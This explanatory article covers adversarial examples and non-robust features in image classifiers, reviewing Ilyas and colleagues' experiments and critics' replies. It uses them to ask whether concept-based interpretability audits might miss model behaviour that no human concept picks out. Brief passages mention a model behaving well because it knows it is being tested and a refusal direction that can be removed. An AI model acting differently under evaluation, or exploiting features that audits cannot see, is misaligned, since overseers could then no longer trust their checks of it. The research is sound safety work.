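# Predictive features that people cannot perceive, and what they mean for auditing AI models through human concepts

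## What are features, adversarial examples and concept-based audits?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it. Modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers that a computer tunes on labelled examples. They are accurate, but someone with access to the network can make it mislabel a picture by shifting each pixel by an amount too small for the eye to notice. A classifier that correctly labelled a photograph "dog" will then return "cat", often with high confidence. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a well-known case in which a classifier labelled an altered picture of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

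For years the usual explanation was that such networks had memorised noise in their training pictures. In 2019 a group at MIT argued that many of these invisible changes alter patterns that do predict the correct label but that people cannot perceive. This matters beyond image recognition, because one way to check an AI model for dangerous behaviour is to look inside it for human concepts, such as deception or awareness of being tested. If part of what drives the model's behaviour matches no human concept, the search could miss it.

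### Why training does not favour visible patterns

Training begins with a large set of pictures and their correct labels. For each picture, the network computes a score for every label, and a formula called the loss turns those scores into one number that is high when the answer is wrong and low when it is right. The computer then repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the network, called parameters, to lower the average loss. The formula doesn't reward the network for using an animal's ears rather than a faint pattern in its fur.

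In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made this point precise. They define a feature as any function that takes an input and returns a number. How furry a picture looks is a feature, and so is a weighted sum of ten thousand pixel values. If y is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, a feature f is useful when the average of y·f(x) over the data is above zero, which means that f tends to be high for cats and low for dogs. In their simplified model, a classifier computes a weighted sum of its features and takes the sign of the total, and training lowers the loss by making that total agree better with the label. Only a feature's usefulness therefore affects training, so a tail has no advantage over an equally predictive pattern that people cannot see.

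The dog labelled "cat" therefore does not necessarily mean that training went wrong. In *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, the lecture notes of Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), the error is attributed to a gap between what engineers optimise and what they expect a network to learn in the process.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. To make one from a picture, the attacker keeps the model's parameters fixed and searches for the small change to the picture, δ, that raises the loss most. The perturbation budget, usually written ε, limits the size of δ. Under the L-infinity norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 4/255 lets every red, green and blue value move by up to 4 steps on the usual scale from 0 to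 255. Under the L2 norm, the size is the straight-line distance between the original and changed pictures, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. An L2 budget lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or all of them slightly.

Such tiny changes can add up to a large effect in a linear classifier, the simplest kind, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. To raise the score, an attacker increases every value with a positive weight by ε and decreases every value with a negative weight by ε. The score then rises by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 4/255, the score rises by about 24, although no value moves by more than 1.6% of its range. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score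 by less than 0.1. Deep networks are not linear, but many are piecewise linear, and one hypothesis is that small changes add up in them in the same way.

Ilyas and colleagues use the attacker's budget to divide useful features into robust and non-robust ones. A robust feature stays useful under the most damaging change the budget allows; formally, the average of the lowest value that y·f(x + δ) can reach is above zero. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust, and the attacker can break its link with the label or reverse it. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a later reply to critics, gives the example of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The feature keeps the correct sign if the attacker can move it by only 0.1, but if the budget let the attacker move it by 2, a cat would score as a dog.

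This definition doesn't mention people, who come in through the choice of budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treated the budget as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person" and expected later work to improve it. "Non-robust" is therefore a measurable but imperfect substitute for "invisible". A pale mark that people can just make out is non-robust if a change within the budget can erase it, and a regularity that everyone overlooks is robust if it survives every such change. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but their definitions don't imply that brittle features are incomprehensible.

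Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it in 2017, is the standard way to stop a network from relying on non-robust features. It replaces the ordinary loss with the highest loss that any allowed change can cause:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters and L for the loss. The computer takes a batch of pictures, searches for the most damaging allowed change to each, and updates the parameters on the altered pictures. The search takes small steps that raise the loss, and after each step the computer trims the change back into the budget. Since an attacker can make a non-robust feature point to a wrong label, relying on such a feature raises the loss during this training.

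The method partly works. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong classifiers trained this way on the ImageNet collection of photographs, with a budget of 4/255. Their accuracy ranges from 71.0% to 79.7% on unaltered pictures and from 42.2% to 62.3% under a standard set of attacks.

Making a classifier robust also does not make it categorize images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which two of four robust classifiers disagreed and had 60 people choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched individual people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), whereas the majority view of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two that disagreed could match each person's choice, so the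 result shows only that none of the four did clearly better than the others. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Removing the features that a tiny change can flip evidently leaves others that people do not use.

### Features inside the network

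Researchers who study the insides of models use "feature" in other senses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists three (a neuron, a direction, and a component of a circuit) and attributes the confusion to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. It is clearer to use "feature" for a function of the input and "internal feature" for a neuron or direction in the network that responds to some pattern.

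A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and it produces one number for each input. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer they compute a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a hypothetical "blue" neuron. Its value would be high on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and turning it up or down would move the model's output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for directions. If an activation has d numbers, it is a point in a space of d dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Multiplying the activation and the arrow entry by entry and adding up the products gives one number, the projection,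 which measures how far the activation extends along the arrow. For example, researchers have found a direction that makes a language model more likely to decline requests when they add it to the model's activations, and less likely when they subtract it. Barez and colleagues caution that this direction may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To build one for refusal, they would collect activations from requests the model declined and requests it answered, then train the probe to tell the two sets apart. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

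The two senses of "feature" are connected. Projecting a network's activations onto a direction gives one number for each input, so every internal feature defines a feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes that number as a measure of how strongly a pattern is present in the input. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses furriness as its example, but warns that the number is not always the amount of furriness in the picture. The reverse is not always true. A network's output can depend on a function of the input that no single neuron or direction computes, and then there is no one place inside the network to look for it.

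### How a concept-based audit works

A concept-based audit looks for unwanted behaviour, or its causes, by describing a model's internal activity in human concepts. These are categories that people already have and can state, recognise and apply to new cases. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives two typical targets: false statements and a model's internal record of whether it is under evaluation. Auditors can pick a concept in advance and train a probe to detect it, or they can have an algorithm extract many internal features and ask people or another language model to label each one in a few words.

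A label of this kind can mislead. Under one condition that *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes from the philosopher Freiesleben, a part of a model that represents a concept must become active on instances of that concept. A part can meet this condition and also respond to other things, as when a "coffee" feature activates on coffins. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) add that researchers like to find human-seeming things in networks. Their example is the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers reported in 2017, which tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new word, as a reminder that what it responds to probably differs from human sentiment in ways that nobody has yet worked out.

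A feature's label gives auditors a hypothesis to test. Suppose they find that an internal feature labelled "this is a test" is active whenever a model behaves well. They might hypothesise that the model behaves well because it is being tested. To check, they can make the test look more like ordinary use, or suppress the feature, and see whether the behaviour changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes part of such a check, using a tool that turns activations into sentences. The tool's developers made test prompts more realistic and compared test transcripts with everyday traffic. The tool's measure of the model's awareness of being tested changed as they expected, even where the model never mentioned a test. The same paper points out a difficulty with this kind of testing, which is that auditors know the right answer about a hidden objective only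 when researchers have planted it themselves.

### The worry, and four claims to keep apart

An explanation of a model's output is faithful if it gives what produced the output, and human-meaningful if people can make sense of it. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a model that relies on non-robust features can be both. If an explanation of the panda picture's label mentions only ears and fur, it leaves out part of what produced the label, but adding the rest would mean citing patterns that people can't make sense of. Simplifying the explanation hides features that the model uses, so Ilyas and colleagues propose changing how models are trained instead.

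The same reasoning raises a problem for audits based on human concepts. A list of concepts might fit a model's activity well and still omit whatever the model does with patterns outside the list, and nobody can tell from the list how much is missing. But even if people cannot see a pattern in a picture, they may still be able to make sense of it. For the linear classifier above, one line of algebra describes the attack completely, although no one could see it in the photograph. The argument is also about image classifiers. Whether it applies to language models, whose input is words that people can read, is an empirical question.

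Much of the confusion here comes from conflating four claims about a feature, none of which implies the next. The first is that the feature is invisible, meaning that people cannot perceive it in the input. The second is that it is unnamed, meaning that no existing human concept picks it out. The third is that it is impossible to explain, whatever teaching or technical help people get. The fourth is that it is relevant to harm, meaning that some harmful behaviour of the model depends on it.

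People cannot see the fine, high-frequency detail of a photograph, or see it only as meaningless static, but engineers have long had a name for it. Some features in chess have no name but can still be explained. Hewitt and colleagues describe work in which researchers extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four grandmasters, all of them world champions in some form of the game. The grandmasters could already see every piece on the board but lacked the concepts. Barez and colleagues count such features as concepts too, and note that the field has hardly studied the ones that do not fit human categories.

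"Impossible to explain" is the hardest of the four to establish, because it rules out every explanation that anyone might try. Buckner leaves open whether the inscrutable features are real properties of the world that only an "alien" kind of perception can pick up, or artefacts of the method, like lens flare in a photograph, which is puzzling until someone explains the optics. He also doubts that an explanation in terms of features people can never see would give them the feeling of understanding, but that is a weaker claim than that no correct explanation exists.

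A feature would defeat a concept-based audit if harmful behaviour depended on it and the auditors had no concept for it. Evidence for one of these conditions is not evidence for the other. A pattern that separates pandas from gibbons could remain unexplained forever without endangering anyone. Features that do matter for harm can be familiar, such as refusal. A model that someone has pushed away from refusing may answer requests that it should decline.

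## How was it shown that image classifiers use features people cannot see?

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the tiny changes in adversarial examples alter patterns that really go with a label or only exploit noise that a network happened to memorise. A second network should be able to learn something from these changes that helps it classify other pictures only if the patterns are real. They trained a second network on photographs that nearly all looked mislabelled to a person, because each label matched only an invisible change to the picture. This network correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary photographs, where guessing would have scored 10%.

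What this result means depends on some exact definitions, and on a second version of the experiment that scored lower but is better evidence.

### Definitions

Ilyas and colleagues first rescale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. Otherwise, multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as useful. They then measure usefulness and robustness by degree. A feature f is ρ-useful if the average of y·f(x) is at least ρ (rho), for some ρ above zero. It is γ-robustly useful if the average of the lowest value that y·f(x + δ) can reach is at least γ (gamma), for some γ above zero.

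The rescaling keeps both averages at or below 1. If the first average is negative, −f is useful instead. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0, so its worst-case average is negative.

For a linear feature, which is a weighted sum of pixel values, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out the worst-case average exactly:

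robust usefulness = usefulness − ε · (‖a‖\* / ‖a‖Σ)

Here, a is the list of weights and ε is the attacker's budget. The numerator, ‖a‖\*, is how far a budget of 1 can move the weighted sum. The denominator, ‖a‖Σ, is how much the weighted sum varies over the data. A linear feature is therefore fragile when small changes to the pixels move it far relative to how much it normally varies.

Goh then looked for useful but fragile features in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Goh took only the pictures of trucks and frogs and split them into patterns from coarse to fine. The finer patterns were less useful and more fragile, and no single pattern was clearly both useful and fragile. However, adding up many fragile, nearly useless patterns produced a feature that was both.

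### A worked example

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already shown mathematically how this can happen. In its example, many weak features are together more accurate than one strong feature. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) tests its ideas on synthetic data with a similar pattern, using a few strong robust features and a larger number of weak non-robust ones.

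In a version with round numbers, each input is a list of 101 numbers, and the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, the numbers are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The first has mean y, and each of the other 100 has mean 0.2y.

A classifier that uses only the first number predicts y from that number's sign. The number's mean is one standard deviation from zero, so the prediction is right 84.1% of the time. Using one of the weak numbers alone is barely better than chance, at 57.9%. But the sum of all 100 weak numbers has mean 20y and variance 100, so its mean is two standard deviations from zero and its sign matches y 97.7% of the time.

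The best linear combination weights each number by its mean divided by its variance, which gives the first number a weight of 1 and each of the other 100 a weight of 0.2. If y is +1, the total has mean 1 + 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 5 and variance 1 + 100 × 0.2² = 5. The mean is 5/√5 = 2.24 standard deviations from zero, which gives an accuracy of 98.7%.

If an attacker shifts every number by 0.4 against the label, the first number's mean falls from 1 to 0.6, which is still on the correct side of zero. The mean of each weak number falls from 0.2 to −0.2, so the mean of their sum falls from 20 to −20. The mean of the best mix becomes 0.6 + 100 × 0.2 × (−0.2) = −3.4, which is 1.52 standard deviations on the wrong side of zero.

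| What the classifier uses | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Usefulness | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 84.1% | 72.6% | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| One weak number | 57.9% | 42.1% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Sum of the 100 weak numbers | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.89 | −0.89 |
| Best linear mix | 98.7% | 6.4% | 0.91 | −0.62 |

The last two columns apply the definitions above. For example, the sum of the weak numbers has an overall variance of 500, of which 100 comes from chance and 400 from the difference between the two classes. Dividing its mean of 20 by √500 gives 0.89. By this measure the sum is a more useful feature than the first number, but the attacker can reverse it completely.

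The linear classifier that does best under this attack ignores the 100 weak numbers, because any weight on them would now push it toward the wrong answer. Ignoring them lowers its accuracy on unattacked inputs by 14.6 percentage points.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that more complicated classifiers cannot avoid the trade-off in their version of the example. The first number equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak number has mean ηy, and the attacker may move it by up to 2η. The attacker can therefore give the weak numbers of a +1 input the same distribution as those of a genuine −1 input, so that only the first number can distinguish the two. Any value of the first number is at most p/(1 − p) times as likely on the attacked input as on the genuine one. A classifier that errs on a fraction e of ordinary inputs is therefore right on at most e · p/(1 − p) of attacked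 inputs. With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

Data do not always force a choice between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues describe a two-dimensional problem in which some boundary between the classes is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but standard training still produces a boundary that uses the fragile coordinate.

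Goh pointed out that the definitions also have a loophole. For example, a feature could be the first number plus three times a useless number, which has mean 0 and variance 1 for both classes. This feature is useful because its mean is y, but it is not robust. If y is +1, lowering each number by 0.4 reduces the feature's mean from 1 to 1 − 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.6. Most of that drop comes from the useless number. The feature therefore counts as useful and non-robust, even though neither number in it is both predictive and fragile, so an experiment has to rule out such mixtures itself.

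### A mismatch between two distances

The example can be reduced to two numbers: the first number and the average of the 100 weak ones. The average has mean 0.2y and a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker who shifts every number by 0.4 moves the average by four of its standard deviations, but moves the first number by less than half of its standard deviation.

Ilyas and colleagues generalized this to two classes with normal (Gaussian) distributions. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the input x has mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the input varies in each direction. The learner estimates μ and Σ from the data and labels a new input by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. This weights each independent direction by its mean divided by its variance, as the best mix did.

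The attacker's budget limits the size of a change δ in ordinary straight-line distance, the L2 norm. The Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), instead measures the change in standard deviations of the data. In directions where the data vary little, a change with a small L2 norm can have a large Mahalanobis distance and greatly shift the classifier's score. In the two-number version of the example, the classifier's weights are 1 and 20, and its score averages 5 when y is +1. An L2 budget of 0.4 lets the attacker lower the score by 0.4 × √(1² + 20²) = 8.0, which reduces accuracy from 98.7% to 8.9%.

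The first of their three theorems measures the damage. It replaces the fixed budget with a penalty C on the size of the change, where C has to be large enough to keep the attacker from moving the input without limit. The loss that the attacker adds is then proportional to

sum over directions of [ (Cσ / (Cσ − 1))² − 1 ],

where σ is the variance in each direction. For a fixed total variance, the sum is smallest when every direction has the same variance, so that the two distances agree up to a constant. Take two directions and C = 4. If both variances are 1, the sum is 1.6, but if they are 1.7 and 0.3 it is 35. The loss in this theorem measures how improbable the attacker can make an input look for its own class. Since μ does not appear in the formula, it does not give the classifier's error rate.

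The second theorem describes what adversarial training learns when the budget is small. The estimated mean stays correct, but the estimated variance in each direction rises from σ to

σ/2 + 1/λ + √(σ/λ + σ²/4),

where λ falls as the attacker's budget grows. Ilyas and colleagues proved it for a slightly relaxed form of the problem that becomes exact as the number of dimensions grows. Putting the two-number example into the formula with 1/λ = 0.1 shows the effect. The larger variance goes from 1 to 1.19, while the smaller one goes from 0.01 to 0.137. The classifier now weights the fragile number 1.7 times as heavily as the sturdy one, where before it was 20 times. In effect, adversarial training mixes the attacker's distance into the data's own.

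The third theorem is about the classifier's gradient, the direction in which its score rises fastest. In the worst case over possible class means, adversarial training brings the gradient closer to the line between the two means. In the example, the angle between the gradient and this line shrinks from 76 to 49 degrees. Ilyas and colleagues offer this as one reason the gradients of robust classifiers look more meaningful to people.

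The Gaussian model shows that useful, non-robust features are possible and what they would do, but experiments are needed to show whether real photographs contain them. Results on Gaussian data may not hold for real images. For example, *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that a classifier on simple Gaussian data can reach perfect test accuracy even if an arbitrarily strong attacker has altered all its training inputs, but this does not carry over to CIFAR-10.

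### Filtering features out of a dataset

Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network to filter out fragile features, because nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the fragile ones directly. A network's final step is a linear classifier applied to the numbers in its second-to-last layer, so they treated those numbers as the features the network uses. They wanted new training pictures in which only the features used by a robust network were still correlated with the label.

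The researchers first trained a robust network with adversarial training. For each training picture x with label y, they recorded the output of the network's second-to-last layer. They then took another training picture, chosen without regard to y, and changed its pixels step by step until it produced nearly the same output in that layer as x did. This took 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10. They gave the changed picture the label y and added it to the new dataset.

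Starting from an unrelated picture filters out features that the robust network ignores. If a frog picture starts as a truck picture, any such feature should keep its value from the truck picture. The starting pictures have no connection with the labels, so these features should no longer predict the label. This assumes that changing the pixels to match one set of features leaves the others unchanged, which is only roughly true.

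Ilyas and colleagues also built a control dataset in the same way, with a standard network as the filter. They trained new classifiers on both datasets using standard training and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test pictures. The attacks used L2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Training pictures | Training method | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
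| Original | Standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Filtered by a robust network | Standard | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Filtered by a standard network | Standard | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust network's pictures produced a partly robust classifier. The control pictures, made by the same unusual procedure, gave almost no robustness, so the procedure was not the reason. The choice of training pictures therefore makes a large difference, even when the training method stays the same. The results held when the new classifier had a different architecture from the network used to make the pictures, so the pictures did not simply encode that network's parameters.

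The pictures in the control mostly look like their starting pictures, so a person would say most of the labels are wrong. Yet the classifier trained on them labeled 87.7% of ordinary pictures correctly. Engstrom and colleagues call this dataset a perfect example of learning without any information that people would find meaningful.

The filter is far from perfect. Under the weaker attack, the classifier trained on the robust network's pictures scored 48.2%, compared with 82.5% for adversarial training. More attack steps and a second kind of attack lowered the 48.2% by no more than two points, so the score was not due to a weak test. The classifier scored 62.5% on filtered test pictures under the same attack, so part of the gap comes from the difference between filtered and ordinary pictures.

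In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment and found a wider gap under stronger attacks. At an L-infinity budget of 3/255, their classifier trained on filtered pictures scored 42.2% and their adversarially trained one scored 83.2%. At 8/255, the scores were 2.0% and 61.6%. The researchers conclude that the filtered pictures still contain non-robust features. The experiment is therefore good evidence that changing the data can reduce a classifier's reliance on such features, but not that filtering removes them from the data.

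### Training on labels that look wrong

The second experiment asks whether non-robust features are enough to learn from on their own. Ilyas and colleagues made the training set as follows:

1. Train a standard classifier on the original pictures.
2. For each picture, choose a target class. In the random version, every class is equally likely. In the fixed version, the target is always the next class in the list, and the last class goes to the first.
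3. Search for a small change that makes the classifier assign the picture to the target class. They used 100 steps and an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.
4. Save the changed picture with the target class as its label.

If a dog's target is "cat", the saved picture still looks like a dog but is labelled "cat". A CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 values, and a budget of 0.5 spread evenly over them changes each by about 0.9% of its range. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new classifier on the relabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered test pictures with their true labels. They repeated the experiment with a budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

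| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 column is easier to interpret because the classes are equal in size, so guessing scores 10%. In Restricted ImageNet, the dog class covers 118 of the 203 original categories, so if test pictures are spread evenly over the categories, a program that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. A model trained on the relabelled sets would not learn to do this, since random targets make all labels equally common and fixed targets give the dogs another label. But a high score on Restricted ImageNet still depends heavily on classifying dogs correctly.

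These results would be very hard to explain if the changes exploited only memorised noise, because a classifier trained on such noise would have learned nothing useful for new pictures. To guard against accidental tuning to the familiar test set, Ilyas and colleagues also tested both classifiers on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of pictures collected by other researchers. The random-target classifier scored 55% on it and the fixed-target one 44%.

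The evidence that people cannot see these features is weaker than the evidence that classifiers use them. It consists of the small limit on how much each picture could be changed and sample pictures in which the changes are nearly impossible to see. Ilyas and colleagues did not have viewers label the pictures. Still, any information viewers could have picked up from the changes had to fit within that limit.

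### Why the lower score is stronger evidence

When target labels are chosen at random, a feature that people can see might still become correlated with them. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which the attacker can change by only 0.1. After random relabelling, the feature has no connection with the new labels. But an attacker aiming for "cat" may raise it slightly, from −1 to −0.9 for a dog or from 1 to 1.1 for a cat. Pictures labelled "cat" then have slightly higher values on average than those labelled "dog". Because real cats also have higher values, a new classifier could learn a little about them from a perfectly robust feature.

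*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect. Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-target set, using only ten robust linear features from CIFAR-10. It scored 23.5% on ordinary test pictures, well above chance. Goh regards this as a weak lower bound on the effect, because a deep network might find more. Some of the 63.3% accuracy may therefore come from robust features.

With fixed targets, relying on the leak makes a classifier less accurate on real pictures. Suppose every dog is relabelled "cat" and every cat "dog". The feature is −0.9 on all the pictures labelled "cat", even after the attacker has raised it as far as possible. A classifier that used it would learn that low values mean "cat" and would get real cats wrong. The same goes for anything else the small change cannot reverse, such as ears and tails. When Goh trained his linear classifier on the fixed-target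 set, it scored 6.8%, below chance, as this reasoning predicts.

A classifier that scores 43.7% after such training has succeeded even though the robust features in its training images were paired with the wrong labels. This score is better evidence than the higher one from the random version, because the robust features lowered it, whereas they may have raised the other. The result also rules out the loophole in the definitions, in which the attacker alters only the useless part of a mixed feature. The predictive part would then still have been paired with the wrong label, and the new classifier would have failed on ordinary pictures.

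Ilyas and colleagues also measured how often the fixed-target classifier gave the shifted label, which is the answer it would have learned from visible features. On ordinary test pictures, it gave the true class 43.7% of the time and the shifted label 16.2% of the time. So it had learned something from the visible features too, but its answers followed the invisible ones more often.

In another control, they made the changes with a robust network instead of the standard classifier. Changes within the budget barely affect a robust network's output, so they should add few predictive non-robust features. With fixed targets, the new classifier gave the true class 5.8% of the time and the shifted class 65.5%, because it had learned the wrong labels from features people can see. With random targets, the score was 25.2%, which is close to Goh's figure and also above chance, and leakage would explain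 this result too.

Crawford and colleagues found the same effect on CIFAR-10, with 62.0% accuracy for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones. The fixed-target accuracy is ten points lower than in the original experiment but still more than three times what guessing would give.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) extends the random-target result to five sets of medical images, including tissue slides and chest X-rays. All five classifiers did better than chance. On the tissue slides, accuracy averaged equally over the classes was 59.2%, compared with 11% for guessing and 88.6% for a normally trained classifier. The experiment used only random targets, so leakage may account for some of the classifiers' success.

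The same study shows that a feature can predict labels very well in one collection of images and poorly in a slightly altered copy of it. When Mouton and colleagues tested their classifiers on tissue slides with added blur, noise and similar damage, the normally trained classifier's score fell to 24.9%, while an adversarially trained one scored 45.8%.

### Why one attack fools several models

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a picture altered to fool one network also fools another with a different design and different training pictures. This would be odd if each network had its own accidental flaws. Tsipras and colleagues suggested in 2018 that transfer might happen because networks rely on the same fragile patterns, so an attack on those patterns should affect them all. In the worked example, any classifier trained on enough data will use the 100 weak numbers, so the same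 small shift defeats every one.

Ilyas and colleagues tested a prediction of this idea. They made a fixed-target dataset with a standard ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and trained networks of five architectures on it. Each network's accuracy on ordinary test pictures indicated how readily its architecture picks up the ResNet-50's non-robust features. They then attacked normally trained networks of the same five architectures with adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. The attacks more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the relabelled pictures. The pattern held when they counted an attack as successful only if the attacked network gave the label that the attacker had chosen.

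Preetum Nakkiran, a critic of their account, tested it further by making adversarial examples designed not to transfer to other networks. New classifiers trained on them could not learn to label ordinary pictures. Engstrom and colleagues added this dataset to their plot of how well classifiers learn from adversarial examples against how often those examples transfer, and it fell on the same trend line. They accept that such examples are flaws in a particular network, and say they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features.

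This evidence is a correlation across five architectures, which is a small sample. Networks designed like the ResNet-50 might both learn more from its altered pictures and share more of its weaknesses because they process pictures in a similar way.

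## Do these features belong to the data or to the network?

The fixed-target experiment showed that some adversarial examples alter patterns that real photographs share. Others may exploit a quirk of one network, caused by its random starting values or the noise it memorised. Engstrom and colleagues call such quirks "bugs". They point out that it would be good news if bugs explained all adversarial examples, because better training might then get rid of them.

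The 2019 experiments ruled that out, but they didn't show how many adversarial examples are bugs, or whether the useful patterns exist independently of how people train networks. In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the work, with replies from the original researchers. In one comment, Goh found that robust features leak into the random-target dataset but not the fixed-target one. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this problem was one of their main reasons for building the fixed-target version. Two other comments are harder to answer.

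### Adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing

An ordinary attack changes an image in the direction that lowers the network's loss fastest, which can add real information about the target class. For example, an attack meant to make the network label a dog as a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) found a way to leave out most of this information.

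Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, then trained ten more from different random starting values. Each step of the new attack changes a picture of a dog to lower the sum of two losses: the attacked network's loss for the label "plane", and the other ten networks' average loss for "dog". The attacked network classifies the finished picture as a plane, while the other ten still classify it as a dog. Nakkiran tested the pictures on a newly trained network that had not been used to make them, then used the pictures to repeat the fixed-target experiment.

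| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Trained on the pictures: gives true class | Trained on the pictures: gives shifted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

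The new attack fools its target network almost as reliably as the earlier one, but its pictures rarely fool other networks. A classifier trained on these pictures learns to associate the wrong labels with features people can see. So small changes to nearly any picture can exploit bugs in a network, and an attack's success on one network is not evidence that it altered a pattern in the data.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that fixing bugs will not end adversarial examples as long as some of them come from useful features. Their own fixed-target classifier had followed the invisible features more often than the visible ones, but Nakkiran's figures for the ordinary attacks are mixed. Under the L2 norm, the new classifier picked the true class slightly more often than the shifted class, but under the L-infinity norm it picked the shifted class 40.4% of the time and the true class 23.7%. Which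 features a new classifier relies on evidently depends on how the attacker made the pictures. Even so, 23.7% is more than twice what guessing would give, although every visible feature pointed to a wrong answer.

A problem with Nakkiran's method is that its second loss rewards any change that makes the ten networks more confident in "dog". The pictures might therefore carry extra evidence for the original class, which would push a new classifier towards the shifted label. Crawford and colleagues ran a version with random targets, where evidence for the original class has no connection with the new label and so cannot have this effect. The classifier scored 11.3%, about the same as guessing, so the pictures do seem to contain almost no information about their targets.

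Nakkiran also built a dataset in which the patterns themselves are not a source of fragility. Every picture is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with a little noise in each pixel, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple linear classifier for this task would withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test picture, although it had been robust after one pass through the data. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed this as a demonstration of what theory had already predicted. They added that networks trained on these pictures stay robust without wrong labels or overfitting.

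Nakkiran's deepest objection is that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous. One can take any robust feature and change its values only on pictures that never occur in the data but lie a tiny step away from pictures that do. The altered feature agrees with the original on every real picture, so it is just as useful, but an attacker can now reverse it. Every dataset with a robust feature therefore also has a non-robust one. Goh exploits a similar weakness by mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one, and he regards a definition that excludes such mixtures as an open problem. Whether a feature is non-robust thus depends partly on the function that a network computes. The claim that the data contain fragile, predictive patterns has to rest on the experiments.

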